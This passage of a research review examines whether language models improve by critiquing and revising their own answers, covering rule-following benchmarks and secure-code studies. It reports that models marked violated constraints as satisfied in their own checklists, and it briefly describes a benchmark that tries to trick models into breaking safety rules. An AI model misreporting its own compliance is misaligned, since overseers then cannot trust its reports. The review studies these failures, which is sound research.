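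The test may also underestimate some models. Even when told what it had failed, GPT-5 reached only 79.0% full compliance, below the older GPT-4.1 at 95.5%. Its item compliance was only slightly higher, at 81.1%, so the answers that failed must have failed nearly every item. Answers cut short by the test's limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) would produce this pattern.

### Checklists that contain the answer

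The large gains from the checklist are weaker evidence about rule-following than they seem. Some of the institutions that set the questions had written their own marking criteria, but most checklists came from reference answers. Language models turned each answer into a list of items, which the researchers then edited, so many items contain part of the solution.

In one biology problem, the model must pick the three correct combinations from a list of eight, each consisting of a type of mimicry or signalling, two species and a trait. One item on the problem's checklist is whether the response identifies only the correct ones, "(i.e., 1, 4, and 8)". For a mathematics problem about a marble that jumps between bins, one item is whether the response recognizes that the escape probability is linear or constant over certain intervals, which is the central step of the proof. A model that sees such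 items during revision learns how to solve the problem as well as how its answer will be marked.

For the bookcase email, a checklist of this kind might include an item on whether the reply offers a free repair instead of a refund. The shop's actual rule is only that made-to-order furniture gets a repair, so the model has to work out that the rule applies. The shop could write the checklist item only if it already knew the right reply.

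The models also wrote their drafts without seeing the checklist, which would be a problem even if it contained only rules. As in the 2023 test with prescribed words, the gain may come from seeing the requirements for the first time and not from review. *RefineBench* reports no control in which models got the checklist in the first prompt, which would be needed to separate the two. The gains of 46 points for Gemini and 44 for Llama therefore can't be credited to review.

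### SpecBench: the rules in the first prompt

SpecBench, the test that Zhang and colleagues built from their 103 rules, avoids this problem because the first prompt contains all the rules for the setting, about 20 of them. In two thirds of the 1,500 requests, the researchers try to get the model to break a safety rule, and they disguise the attempt with tactics taken from real users' attempts to get around safeguards.

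Under the scoring rule described earlier, a safe answer that obeys eight of ten behavioural rules gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and the same answer with one safety breach gets zero. The 0.3 is the reward for safety alone. If it were 1, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

GPT-4.1 was again the judge. Three people checked its verdicts on 1,200 answers (nearly 25,000 verdicts). Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

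Zhang and colleagues gave two models 15 rounds of Self-Refine, with the rules included again in the feedback step. They compared this with two methods that use a separate reward model, which is trained to score the quality of answers. Best-of-15 generates 15 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. TPO generates five answers at a time, compares the best with the worst, and uses the comparison to write suggestions for the next batch.

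| Method | Qwen3-14B, score | Qwen3-14B, tokens per request | Llama-3.1-8B, score | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 51.0% | 946 | 44.5% | 798 |
| Best-of-15 | 53.2% | 14,231 | 47.7% | 12,205 |
| Self-Refine, 15 rounds | 58.0% | 37,626 | 35.2% | 34,199 |
| TPO | 58.8% | 21,583 | 48.0% | 16,917 |

Self-Refine raised Qwen's score by 6.9 points and lowered Llama's by 9.4, using about 40 times as many tokens as a single answer. Qwen's gain is better evidence that review helps than anything in RefineBench, because the draft and the revision were written with the same rules. It was also larger than the gain from choosing among 15 answers, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain it. But the comparison is imperfect because the reward model that chose among the answers judged general quality, not compliance with these particular rules.

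Most of Llama's loss came from the behavioural rules, where its compliance fell from 66.0% to 43.5%, while Qwen's rose from 70.6% to 77.6%. If a model corrects and introduces violations at constant rates, its compliance will usually be near its limit after 15 rounds. On that assumption, Qwen was about 3.5 times as likely to correct a violation of a behavioural rule as to introduce one where it had complied, whereas Llama was more likely to introduce a violation than to correct one. The paper gives no scores for the rounds in between, so it is unclear whether one or two rounds would have worked better for either model.

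Qwen3-14B made about the same gain in a single pass with its built-in thinking mode switched on, in which the model reasons before it answers. It scored 57.3%, within a point of Self-Refine, and used about 1,550 tokens instead of 37,626.

### Align3: checking the rules before answering

Zhang and colleagues also designed Align3, which moves the check into the model's reasoning, before any answer exists. It has three steps:

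1. At the start of its reasoning, the model considers the behavioural rules and plans a helpful, complete answer.
2. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program inserts the safety rules and has the model adjust its plan to remove any risks.
3. Before answering, the model audits the plan against all the rules and fills any gaps.

Review against the written rules raised the score of Qwen3-14B in thinking mode by 5.6 points, from 57.3% to 62.9%, and used about 280 extra tokens. The paper's headline gain is larger, at 11.9 points, because its baseline is the model without thinking mode. Most of the improvement was in safety. The share of answers that broke no safety rule rose from 70.0% to 76.4%, while behavioural compliance rose by only about a point. A smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gained 7.7 points.

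More reasoning did not help by itself. In another condition, the program replaced the marker that ends the model's reasoning with a word such as "Wait", which made the model continue without any new instruction. Qwen used almost exactly as many tokens as with Align3 but scored 57.3%, no better than before. Align3 helped because it brought particular rules to the model's attention at particular points.

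The researchers then removed steps one at a time to see what each contributed:

| Steps used | Score of Qwen3-14B in thinking mode |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| Final audit only | 59.3% |
| Behavioural and safety steps, no audit | 62.0% |
| All three | 62.9% |
| All three, with the audit first | 60.6% to 60.8% |

The audit, which most resembles an ordinary review against the full list, added 1.9 points alone and 0.9 on top of the other two steps. Handling the behavioural and safety rules separately added more points. These differences are small and the ablation covers only one model, so the exact ranking of the steps is uncertain.

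Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models, but only with single answers. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3%, Kimi-K2.5 74.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 66.6%. GPT-5.4 followed every safety rule in 96.8% of its answers, so a reviewer could correct safety breaches in only the remaining 3.2% and might introduce new ones in answers that were already safe.

### One rule at a time

DeCRIM, an earlier method, also divides the rules up as Align3 does, but it does so when reviewing a finished draft. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, had a model split the user's request into single constraints. A critic then checked the draft against each constraint, and if the draft broke any of them, the model revised it using the critic's feedback. This repeated until the critic accepted the answer, up to ten rounds.

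The results are dated because the model that wrote and revised the answers was Mistral 7B. The researchers used two sets of requests. RealInstruct contains 302 requests from real users, with an average of 3.5 constraints each, such as not using hashtags in a social media post. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers to these. IFEval contains 541 artificial requests whose answers a program can check.

Ferraz and colleagues chose their baseline more carefully than many other researchers. They added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to make sure it followed all the constraints, and compared every loop with the results from that prompt. The added sentence raised full compliance on RealInstruct from 75.2% to 76.8%. Self-Refine raised it only to 77.2% and increased the total running time from 2.5 hours to 8.6. On IFEval, the added sentence made no difference and Self-Refine lowered the score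 by 0.6 points.

For DeCRIM, they varied who wrote the list of constraints and who acted as critic:

| List of constraints | Critic | Full compliance, RealInstruct | Full compliance, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None (baseline) | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Written by Mistral | Mistral | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Written by Mistral | Mistral trained as a critic | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| Correct list | Mistral | 78.5% | 62.3% |
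| Correct list | Mistral trained as a critic | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Correct list | GPT-4 | not tested | 68.2% |
| Correct list | Same judge as the final score, or a program | 93.7% | 80.4% |

Splitting the request into a list did not help when Mistral wrote the list and criticised its own draft. A correct list added only about two points on each set. A specification that already consists of separate rules, like the furniture shop's, provides such a list without extra work.

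The quality of the critic mattered far more. When the verdicts were near-perfect (last row), the loop repaired 73% of the failing answers on RealInstruct and about half of those on IFEval. Mistral could therefore fix many of its errors once they were pointed out, but it was bad at finding them. The figures for all the loops are somewhat inflated, because each comes from whichever number of rounds worked best.

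Ferraz and colleagues confirmed this diagnosis by separately testing how well each critic found broken constraints. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that drops when a critic misses violations or raises false alarms. Mistral scored 22, its trained version 40 and GPT-4-Turbo 66, while two groups of crowdworkers scored 67 and 76. The trained version had learned from verdicts and reasoning written by GPT-4-Turbo.

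This test also gives the clearest evidence for checking rules one at a time. GPT-4-Turbo scored 49 when it reasoned about all of a request's constraints together and 66 when it reasoned about each one separately. The separate checks cost about twice as much.

Revisions that improved compliance sometimes lowered the answer's judged quality. On IFEval, a model judging overall quality preferred the original answer to the revised one more often than the reverse (31% to 20%), even when the program supplied the verdicts. On RealInstruct, it usually preferred the revision. Ferraz and colleagues attribute the difference to IFEval's harder, sometimes unachievable constraints.

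### Do newer models notice their own violations?

Two tests from 2026 suggest that newer models' ability to find violations depends on how they are asked to check. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), five commercial models developed ideas over several turns and had to finish with a checklist of the user's constraints. A judge found 282 cases in which the final answer stretched or violated a constraint. The model's own checklist included that constraint in 229 of these cases. The models marked 223 of the 229 as satisfied, sometimes with a hedge, and flagged none as broken. A revision loop that relied on these checklists would have left every violation in place.

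A neutral question from the user worked better in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026). After an agent answered, the user asked, "can you double-check that?" Answers that complied with the rules stayed compliant 80% to 100% of the time, and non-compliant answers often became compliant. GLM showed the opposite pattern, in that its compliant answers tended to become non-compliant and its violations persisted.

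The two results are compatible. The model writes a checklist at the end of an answer in the same pass that produced the violation, and may fill it in as one more part of the format. A user's question starts a new pass and may also suggest that something is wrong.

### Revision with exact verdicts

If the critic is the weak point, replacing it with a program should solve much of the problem. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19 models, including some of the strongest from 2026. The rules covered exact word counts, required words and their positions, forbidden words, and the number and length of sentences. After each draft, a program reported every remaining violation. If a text was too long, for example, the program gave the current length, the target and the number of words to cut. Each model could revise up to eight times.

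GPT-5.6 Sol ended with full compliance in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, averaged over three groups of rules. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 92.8%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 74.0% and Qwen3.7 Plus 69.0%. The lowest score was 17.4%, for the small Qwen3 1.7B. These rates include drafts that passed without revision, so they don't measure the gain from revision. They show that the best current models can almost always satisfy rules of this kind when a program finds the violations.

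Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, ahead of several much newer models. The same model lost 9.4 points on SpecBench when it acted as its own critic. The two tests use different rules, but the contrast fits the DeCRIM finding that a model can be a poor critic and still a competent reviser.

Other models were poor revisers even with perfect feedback. To rule out differences in the drafts, Jiang and colleagues had two models revise the same texts to an exact length. Starting from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. They also told models to add or cut a certain number of words and measured the change. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything between cutting 10 words and adding 20.

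Revision can also be harder when the rules apply to an agent's actions. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools under complex constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors after detailed feedback, the highest rate in the test. OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%.

When a loop with exact feedback failed, the model had usually repeated itself. Depending on the group of rules, 79% to 90% of the failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one, and many ended with the same text three times in a row. Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt, leaving only the task, the current draft and the latest report. In exact-length tasks where the model had repeated itself, this raised the chance of a new draft in the next revision by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. But final success in these cases rose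 by only 11 points for Llama, to 22%, and 5 points for GLM, to 8%.

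## What happened when the method was tested on secure coding rules?

Security is one of the few areas where researchers have tested RCI by name and judged the results with programs rather than another language model. The specification is a list of flaws that code must not contain, which most studies take from a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). One example is SQL injection, where a program pastes a user's text into a database command, so an attacker can type in commands of their own. Static scanners, which read source code without running it, look for patterns that match these flaws.

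One to three rounds of security review made code safer, as measured by scanners, but ten rounds often made it less safe. In a 2026 retest that ran attacks against the finished programs, self-review did not clearly improve security.

### One to three rounds of security review

Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, appear to have been the first to use RCI for this purpose. They gave 150 programming tasks that tend to provoke security mistakes to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and checked the answers mainly with a scanner called Bandit. In both Python and C, RCI was the most promising of the prompting techniques they compared. But they collected only one answer per prompt, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

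For *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (2025), Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues ran a larger test with OpenAI models from 2024. They used 202 Python tasks, each chosen because it tends to provoke a particular weakness, and collected ten answers per task. A program counted as vulnerable only if two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, both found the expected weakness. The researchers excluded programs with invalid syntax so that broken code wouldn't be counted as secure.

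For RCI, they narrowed the usual request for problems to security problems. They also tried adding one sentence to the first prompt that cast the model as a security-conscious programmer. This comparison matters because the plain prompt doesn't mention security. These are the shares of vulnerable programs:

| Method | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.97% | 7.65% | 7.43% |
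| Security sentence | 6.44% | 4.06% | 3.27% |
| Plain prompt, one round of RCI | 4.50% | 3.86% | 2.62% |
| Plain prompt, two rounds | 4.01% | 3.17% | not tested |
| Plain prompt, three rounds | 3.47% | 3.17% | not tested |
| Security sentence, one round | 4.65% | 2.97% | 2.33% |

One round of RCI cut GPT-4o's vulnerable programs from 150 to 53 out of 2,020. The security sentence alone cut them to 66 without any extra model calls, and using both cut them to 47. The gap between 53 and 66 is small enough to be due to chance, and Bruni and colleagues ran no significance tests. No security instruction in the first prompt helped GPT-3.5-turbo much, and several made its code worse, but review helped in every round.

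GPT-4o's drafts avoided the expected weakness 92.6% of the time. Review could therefore help only if it was more than 12 times as likely to remove the weakness from a vulnerable program as to add it to one without it. The model easily met that condition. The figures imply that one round removed the weakness from at least 65% of the vulnerable programs and added it to at most 2.8% of the others.

Review looks even better when the count includes every scanner warning, not just those for the expected weakness. GPT-4o's programs averaged 1.27 warnings with the plain prompt, 1.09 with the security sentence and 0.40 after one round of RCI. So the security sentence mostly prevented the expected weakness, while review also removed many other warnings. Some of these were probably false alarms, which is why the main measure is stricter.

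The scanners also miss many flaws. When Bruni and colleagues told GPT-4o to write the weakness on purpose, both scanners found it in only 18.8% of the programs. GPT-4o can probably write a known flaw on request much more often than that, so the true share of vulnerable programs is likely well above the figures in the table. The comparison between methods still holds if the scanners miss similar shares of each method's flaws.

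Other short self-critique loops have produced similar results. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), three rounds of self-critique with five code models, including CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder, raised the average share of secure programs from 70.7% to 79.4%. The share rose by 6.0 points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third. Every model improved, although later rounds sometimes undid earlier repairs.

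Models seem fairly good at recognizing security flaws when asked. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes a test with 89 programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. The models that wrote the programs correctly identified the vulnerability in 70 of them (79%). But the test included no secure programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

Specific critiques were also associated with more secure code. According to *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), 64% of programs were secure when the model's self-critique named particular lines, functions or weaknesses, compared with 56% when it gave only general advice. This is a correlation, and models may write more specific critiques for tasks they understand better.

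In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), GPT-4o first wrote its own warnings about vulnerabilities to avoid, then wrote the code. On one set of tasks, this cut the rate of the targeted vulnerability from 17.1% to 8.7%. StarCoder2-15B and DeepSeekV2-16B did not improve or got slightly worse.

### Damage to working code

Making a program safer can also break it. Bruni and colleagues tested for this by running GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises with tests. One round of RCI lowered the first-try success rate from 86.8% to 76.7%, while the security sentence left it almost unchanged at 86.7%.

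The scanners had found no vulnerabilities in these programs, so the review had little to fix, but it broke at least 12% of the programs that had worked. The share of exercises for which at least one of ten programs worked barely changed (95.1% before the review, 94.5% after), so the model could still solve nearly all the exercises, but less reliably.

Bruni and colleagues suggest that the model may have broken programs while trying to make them more secure. The RCI prompts may have contributed, since neither repeats the original task. Without the task in the prompt, the model could easily add checks that reject input the program is supposed to accept.

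They also built RCI into a chat program, where it often delayed answers by more than ten seconds and made them too wordy. They concluded that RCI was impractical for most uses despite its good security scores, and they preferred the security sentence.

### Ten rounds of revision

Programmers often ask a model to revise the same code many times, and not only for security. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, studied how this affects code that starts out secure. They took ten C and Java programs that scanners and experts had found free of vulnerabilities, and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row for each of four kinds of request. They then checked all 400 revised programs with scanners and by hand.

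| Request | Distinct vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code faster or leaner | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" the code, with no further detail | 67 | 14 |
| Find and fix security problems | 38 | 7 |

The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. The paper's headline figure is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The original programs had none, so that percentage must be relative to an early round, and the counts are easier to interpret.

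The security requests were the closest to RCI, although they asked for review and revision in a single prompt. They caused the least damage, but still introduced 38 vulnerabilities into ten clean programs. Only 27% of these rounds brought a net improvement, mostly in the first three rounds of a chain, and the code was less secure overall by the end of the chains. GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions, added layers of encryption or validation that didn't fit together, or used outdated methods.

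*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, March 2026) reported a similar experiment with 24 short Python and Java programs that already had security defences and tests. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request, which made 96 chains of revisions. In Semgrep scans, 43.7% of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. The share was 52.8% for requests to add features, 44.5% for vague requests, 38.2% for requests to improve performance and 28.6% for explicit requests to harden security.

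These percentages are approximate. For each kind of request, 28.6% of the 24 chains would be 6.9 chains, and the four shares average 41.0%, not 43.7%. The percentages also include minor findings. When Chen and colleagues counted only serious findings, 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The average number of serious findings per program hardly changed for any of the three models.

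### How SCAFFOLD-CEGIS prevents the loss

Scanners look for dangerous code, so they can easily miss the removal of protective code. In one chain, the model responded to a request to simplify a program by deleting a function that checked users' input. The database commands were still in a safe form, so Semgrep and CodeQL reported nothing new. Similarly, the bookcase email lost its exact closing sentence while the model was working on the email's length.

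SCAFFOLD-CEGIS turns these protections into explicit rules before each revision. It works in four steps:

1. A program marks the code that must survive. It looks for telling function names, such as those that start with "validate", and for patterns such as permission checks. It also traces data from risky operations back to the user's input to find protective functions with unusual names.
2. The model revises the code, with the marked parts listed as constraints.
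3. Four checks decide whether to accept the new version. The tests must pass, the scanner must find no new serious vulnerabilities, the change must stay within a size limit, and the most important marked parts must still be there.
4. If a check fails, the model receives a report and tries again. After too many failures, the old version stays. The system also stores lessons from failures, such as not to delete validation functions, for use in later rounds.

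Chen and colleagues compared this system with simpler methods on GPT-5-Nano. They used Claude Opus 4.5 as a separate reviewer to find security problems that a scanner would miss, such as unchecked input.

| Method | Chains with more serious scanner findings | Chains with more hidden problems |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security guidance in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% |
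| Reject versions with new scanner findings | 0% | 20.8% |
| Reject versions that fail tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject on either ground | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

Self-Refine did no better than including security guidance in the prompt. Some methods have zeros in the first column because they are designed to reject any version that raises the scanner's count. The second column is more informative, although it relies on a model's judgement.

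Chen and colleagues argue that a scanner alone makes hidden problems worse, since the model may respond to a clean scan by making bigger changes. The evidence for this is weak because, if each method ran on 96 chains, the rise from 12.5% to 20.8% is only eight chains and could be chance. The fall to 2.1% is more convincing.

The full system completed only 77% of its tasks, compared with 100% without any checks, because it sometimes kept the old code. Making fewer changes may therefore explain some of its advantage, but not all of it, since rejecting versions on either scanner or test results led to even fewer changed lines but left hidden problems in 12.5% of chains. Retries after a rejection succeeded 53% of the time with the stored lessons, compared with 23% without them.

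### Why the short and long tests disagree

The biggest difference between the studies is probably the starting code. Bruni et al. chose tasks that provoke mistakes, so their drafts contained flaws to remove. Shukla et al. and Chen et al. started with code that already had its defences, so there was little to repair and a lot that revision could damage.

In the short tests, most of the gain came in the first round, and GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from the third. After the easy repairs are done, further rounds can still damage sound code. In the Shukla experiment, most of the improvements came in the first three rounds, and the researchers recommend no more than three rounds in a row without a human review.

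The requests also differed. RCI asked only for security problems, whereas most of the long chains asked for something else, such as new features or speed. Those chains are good evidence about ordinary programming with a model, but weaker evidence about self-critique against a specification. The chains that asked for security are the fairer comparison, and they did less damage in both experiments.

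Growth in the code is another possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% increase in complexity was associated with about 14% more vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07 to 0.16) between the number of lines changed and whether security got worse. Complexity and lines changed are different measures, since a model can rewrite many lines without making a program more complex.

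Finally, the experiments counted different things. The strict measure in the RCI test covered one expected weakness per program, so a new flaw of another kind wouldn't show up. This can't explain the whole gain, because total warnings also fell. But scanners are also unreliable, and a revision that hides a flaw from the scanner would count as a repair. In the study of human feedback above, Semgrep agreed with human reviewers on only 65% of programs and CodeQL on 61%. CodeQL passed 80% of the programs as secure, while the human reviewers passed 61%.

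### A retest with real attacks

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, October 2026) reviewed 628 studies on improving the quality of code from language models and reported new experiments. Kadam described RCI as the strongest security result among the prompting methods, but noted that nobody had compared it with other methods given the same number of model calls. The main experiment made this comparison for Self-Refine but not for RCI.

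Each method had four calls per task, which for Self-Refine covers a draft and one full round. Best-of-four generates four separate answers, discards those that fail the public tests and picks the one with the lowest weighted count of warnings from code analyzers. The table shows the share of programs with a security warning, where lower is better, and the share of server programs in the BaxBench benchmark that both work and withstand its attacks.

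| Model | Warnings, single answer | Warnings, Self-Refine | Warnings, best-of-four | Working and secure, single answer | Working and secure, Self-Refine | Working and secure, best-of-four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7% | 38.1% | 31.2% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.9% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 26.4% | 28.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.8% | 40.7% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 35.0% | 40.1% |
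| Gemma 4 26B | 48.7% | 40.2% | 38.3% | 30.2% | 33.7% | 37.1% |

Self-Refine reduced warnings on all four models by more than the margin of error. Its gains against real attacks were only 1 to 4 points, all within the margin of error, but they were all in the same direction, so there may be a small real benefit. On CWEval, another set of tasks that tests both function and security, one model's score rose slightly and three fell slightly, all by amounts that could be due to chance.

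Best-of-four did better than Self-Refine on every figure in the table, but the comparison isn't quite even because best-of-four used analyzers and tests, while Self-Refine had only the model's own critique. The methods that revise their answers also tended to stop early, using about 60% of their allowed calls on average.

Giving the model an analyzer's findings had a much larger effect on warnings. The share of Claude Opus 5.5's programs with a security warning fell to 13.8%, but its BaxBench score rose by only 3 points, again within the margin of error. The two Gemma models gained 5 to 6 points, which exceeded the margin of error but was no better than best-of-four.

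The same gap appeared when Kadam compared 29 published security techniques of all kinds on Gemma 4 31B. Compared with picking the best of about four answers, 23 of the techniques produced fewer scanner warnings, but only 6 produced more programs that both worked and were secure. This weakens the case for RCI, whose security gains were measured with scanners.

The retest also found that the damage to working code depended on the model and the benchmark. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, Self-Refine lowered the success rate of Gemma 4 31B from 96.1% to 85.0% and that of Claude Opus 5.5 from 96.4% to 89.5%. The other two models, which started lower, improved slightly. On programming contests held after the models' training, Self-Refine had no detectable effect on any of the four.

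Kadam suggests that the models may have seen HumanEval's problems during training, so a first answer from memory would be better than a revision, or that they may have started so close to a perfect score that revision was more likely to lower it than raise it. Either could also explain part of GPT-4o-mini's ten-point loss after RCI. But scores also fell on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks in real codebases, where Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 75.2% to 68.5% with Self-Refine, a loss just beyond the margin of error.

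## Which rules does self-review fail to enforce?

Self-review is least reliable for rules that require judgement, contain exceptions or compete with other instructions, because the reviewing model often misses violations. Violations of other rules, such as an exact word count or a limit on how many actions an agent may take, are hard to fix even after they are detected. The table classifies rules by where review tends to fail. Few studies measure detection and repair for the same rule, so most rows combine results from separate tests, and some entries are inferences.

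| Type of rule | Example | Noticing a violation | Fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and lengths | At most 120 words | Unreliable unless the model actually counts | Can take several rounds, even with exact feedback |
| Exact wording and format | A closing sentence to copy | Fairly easy | Easy for the strongest models, but later edits can undo it |
| Prohibitions | A banned phrase | Usually easy | Easy, unless the model habitually does the banned thing |
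| Conditions and exceptions | A refund, except on made-to-order goods | Hard | Probably easy once the model knows which case applies |
| Conflicts and priorities | A house rule against a customer's request | Hard without a checklist | Impossible if the rules contradict each other |
| Rules over several steps | Use a tool at most once | Requires a record of earlier steps | Sometimes impossible after the step |
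| Judgement | A friendly tone | Hard | Hard to measure |

### One round on another email

Several of these failures can occur in one round, as in this invented example. A customer writes to the furniture shop 20 days after delivery because a desk drawer jams. She mentions that she chose the colour, but the order record lists the desk as a stock item, so the shop should offer her a full refund. The draft makes that offer. It is also 131 words long and says a technician could repair the drawer on Tuesday, a date that is not in the order record.

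| Rule | Draft | Critique | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 120 words | Broken (131) | "About 115 words", passes | Broken (124) |
| 2. Banned phrase | Obeyed | Passes | Obeyed |
| 3. Exact closing sentence | Obeyed | Passes | Broken |
| 4. Refund or repair | Obeyed | Flagged | Broken |
| 5. No invented dates | Broken | Flagged | Obeyed |
| 6. Friendly tone | Obeyed | Passes | Obeyed |

The model estimated the length instead of counting. It took the choice of colour to mean that the desk was made to order, so it replaced a correct refund with a repair. It correctly removed the date of the Tuesday visit, but it also changed "every weekday from 9 to 5" in the closing sentence to "during opening hours". This round of review fixed one of the two violations but broke two of the four rules the draft had followed, so item compliance fell from 67% to 50%.

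*Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) reports that regenerating a whole answer often breaks constraints it had already met, as happened with the closing sentence. The framework therefore changes only the passages that the feedback concerns. That would have protected the closing sentence but not the refund, because the critique had wrongly flagged it.

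### How often models notice broken rules

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured detection separately from repair. They collected 842 instructions, averaging more than five constraints each, and 6,011 answers from 16 models. Scripts or trained students determined whether each answer met each constraint. Language models, given a checklist of the constraints, then made the same judgements, as did a separate group of people.

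The table gives F1 for broken constraints, the measure that the DeCRIM study used for its critics.

| Judge | F1 for broken constraints |
|---|---|
| People | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61 |
| GLM-4.6 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 |

On these figures, if Gemini 3 Pro missed as many violations as it raised false alarms, it found 68% of the broken constraints. About a quarter of all constraints were broken, so it also wrongly flagged about 11% of those that the answers met. If, as in the earlier example, the reviser fixes 75% of the flagged violations, breaks half of the wrongly flagged rules and breaks 1% of the other rules that the draft met, the repair rate is 0.51 and the damage rate is 0.064. Compliance then approaches a limit of about 89%, so the loop would improve drafts that obey 75% of their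 rules and harm drafts that obey 95%.

The estimate is rough because the false alarm rate could change with the quality of the drafts. Better drafts may also be harder to review. Judges ranked answers less accurately when stronger models had written them, when the instructions had more constraints, or when the conversation had at least four turns. The test doesn't isolate any bias towards a model's own work, which could make self-review worse than these scores suggest.

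### Counts and lengths

Of the seven categories of constraint in the test, judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints. That seems at odds with other evidence that models are bad at estimating the length of their own answers. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to state the word count at the end of each answer. In the examples they plot, models tended to exceed shorter targets and underreport their word counts, and to fall short of longer targets and overreport them. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the target word count regardless of how much it had written.

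The two results probably differ because numerical constraints include small counts, such as three bullet points, and because reasoning models can count a short text word by word. In its thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an answer, counted the words and revised it. This helped somewhat with short targets but failed with longer ones. An upper limit like the shop's is also easier to meet than an exact target. On a scale of 0 to 100, o3-mini scored 99.5 for upper limits and 75.4 for exact lengths.

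A program that counts the words removes the detection problem, but fixing the length can still take several rounds. How long it took in the exact-feedback test by Jiang and colleagues depended on the kind of rule: an exact length with some required phrases, the placement of particular words, or sentence rules, which include forbidden words. The table shows full compliance in the draft, after one revision and after eight:

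| Model | Exact length | Word placement | Sentence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 32.4% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 91.3% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 99.8% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 42.4% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 64.8% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.0% → 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 25.1% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 56.0% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.2% → 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% → 6.3% → 70.1% | 44.8% → 50.2% → 54.8% | 77.1% → 90.6% → 97.1% |

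Even GPT-5.6 Sol fixed only 29% of the drafts that missed an exact length requirement in its first revision, although it had the exact number of words to add or cut. A loop limited to one or two rounds would have left many of these answers at the wrong length. Since the loop stopped as soon as an answer complied, later rounds could raise the number of compliant answers but not lower it.

### Exact wording and format

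Rules about word placement can be harder for weaker models to follow than rules about exact length. DeepSeek V4 Flash started far higher on word placement than on exact length but ended lower, and its word placement barely improved after the third revision. One likely reason is that inserting a word moves every later word, so fixing one placement can break another.

The shop's closing sentence is simpler because the model only has to copy it. But a self-review loop that checks only the items it was meant to fix will miss any errors introduced into that sentence during revision.

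### Prohibitions and habits

Models usually obey simple prohibitions. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, they stretched or violated 2.5% of prohibitions and 19.8% of resource limits, such as budgets. The second figure is less certain because it covers only seven constraints, and a language model sorted the constraints into types.

A model can also break a prohibition by announcing that it has obeyed it. Vasileva found 3,721 cases in which an answer met a constraint but a note added to it did not, such as "I avoided the letter 'j'", which contains the forbidden letter. A self-critique loop might encourage notes like this. The revised email would break rule 2 again if it ended with a note that the phrase "any inconvenience" is gone.

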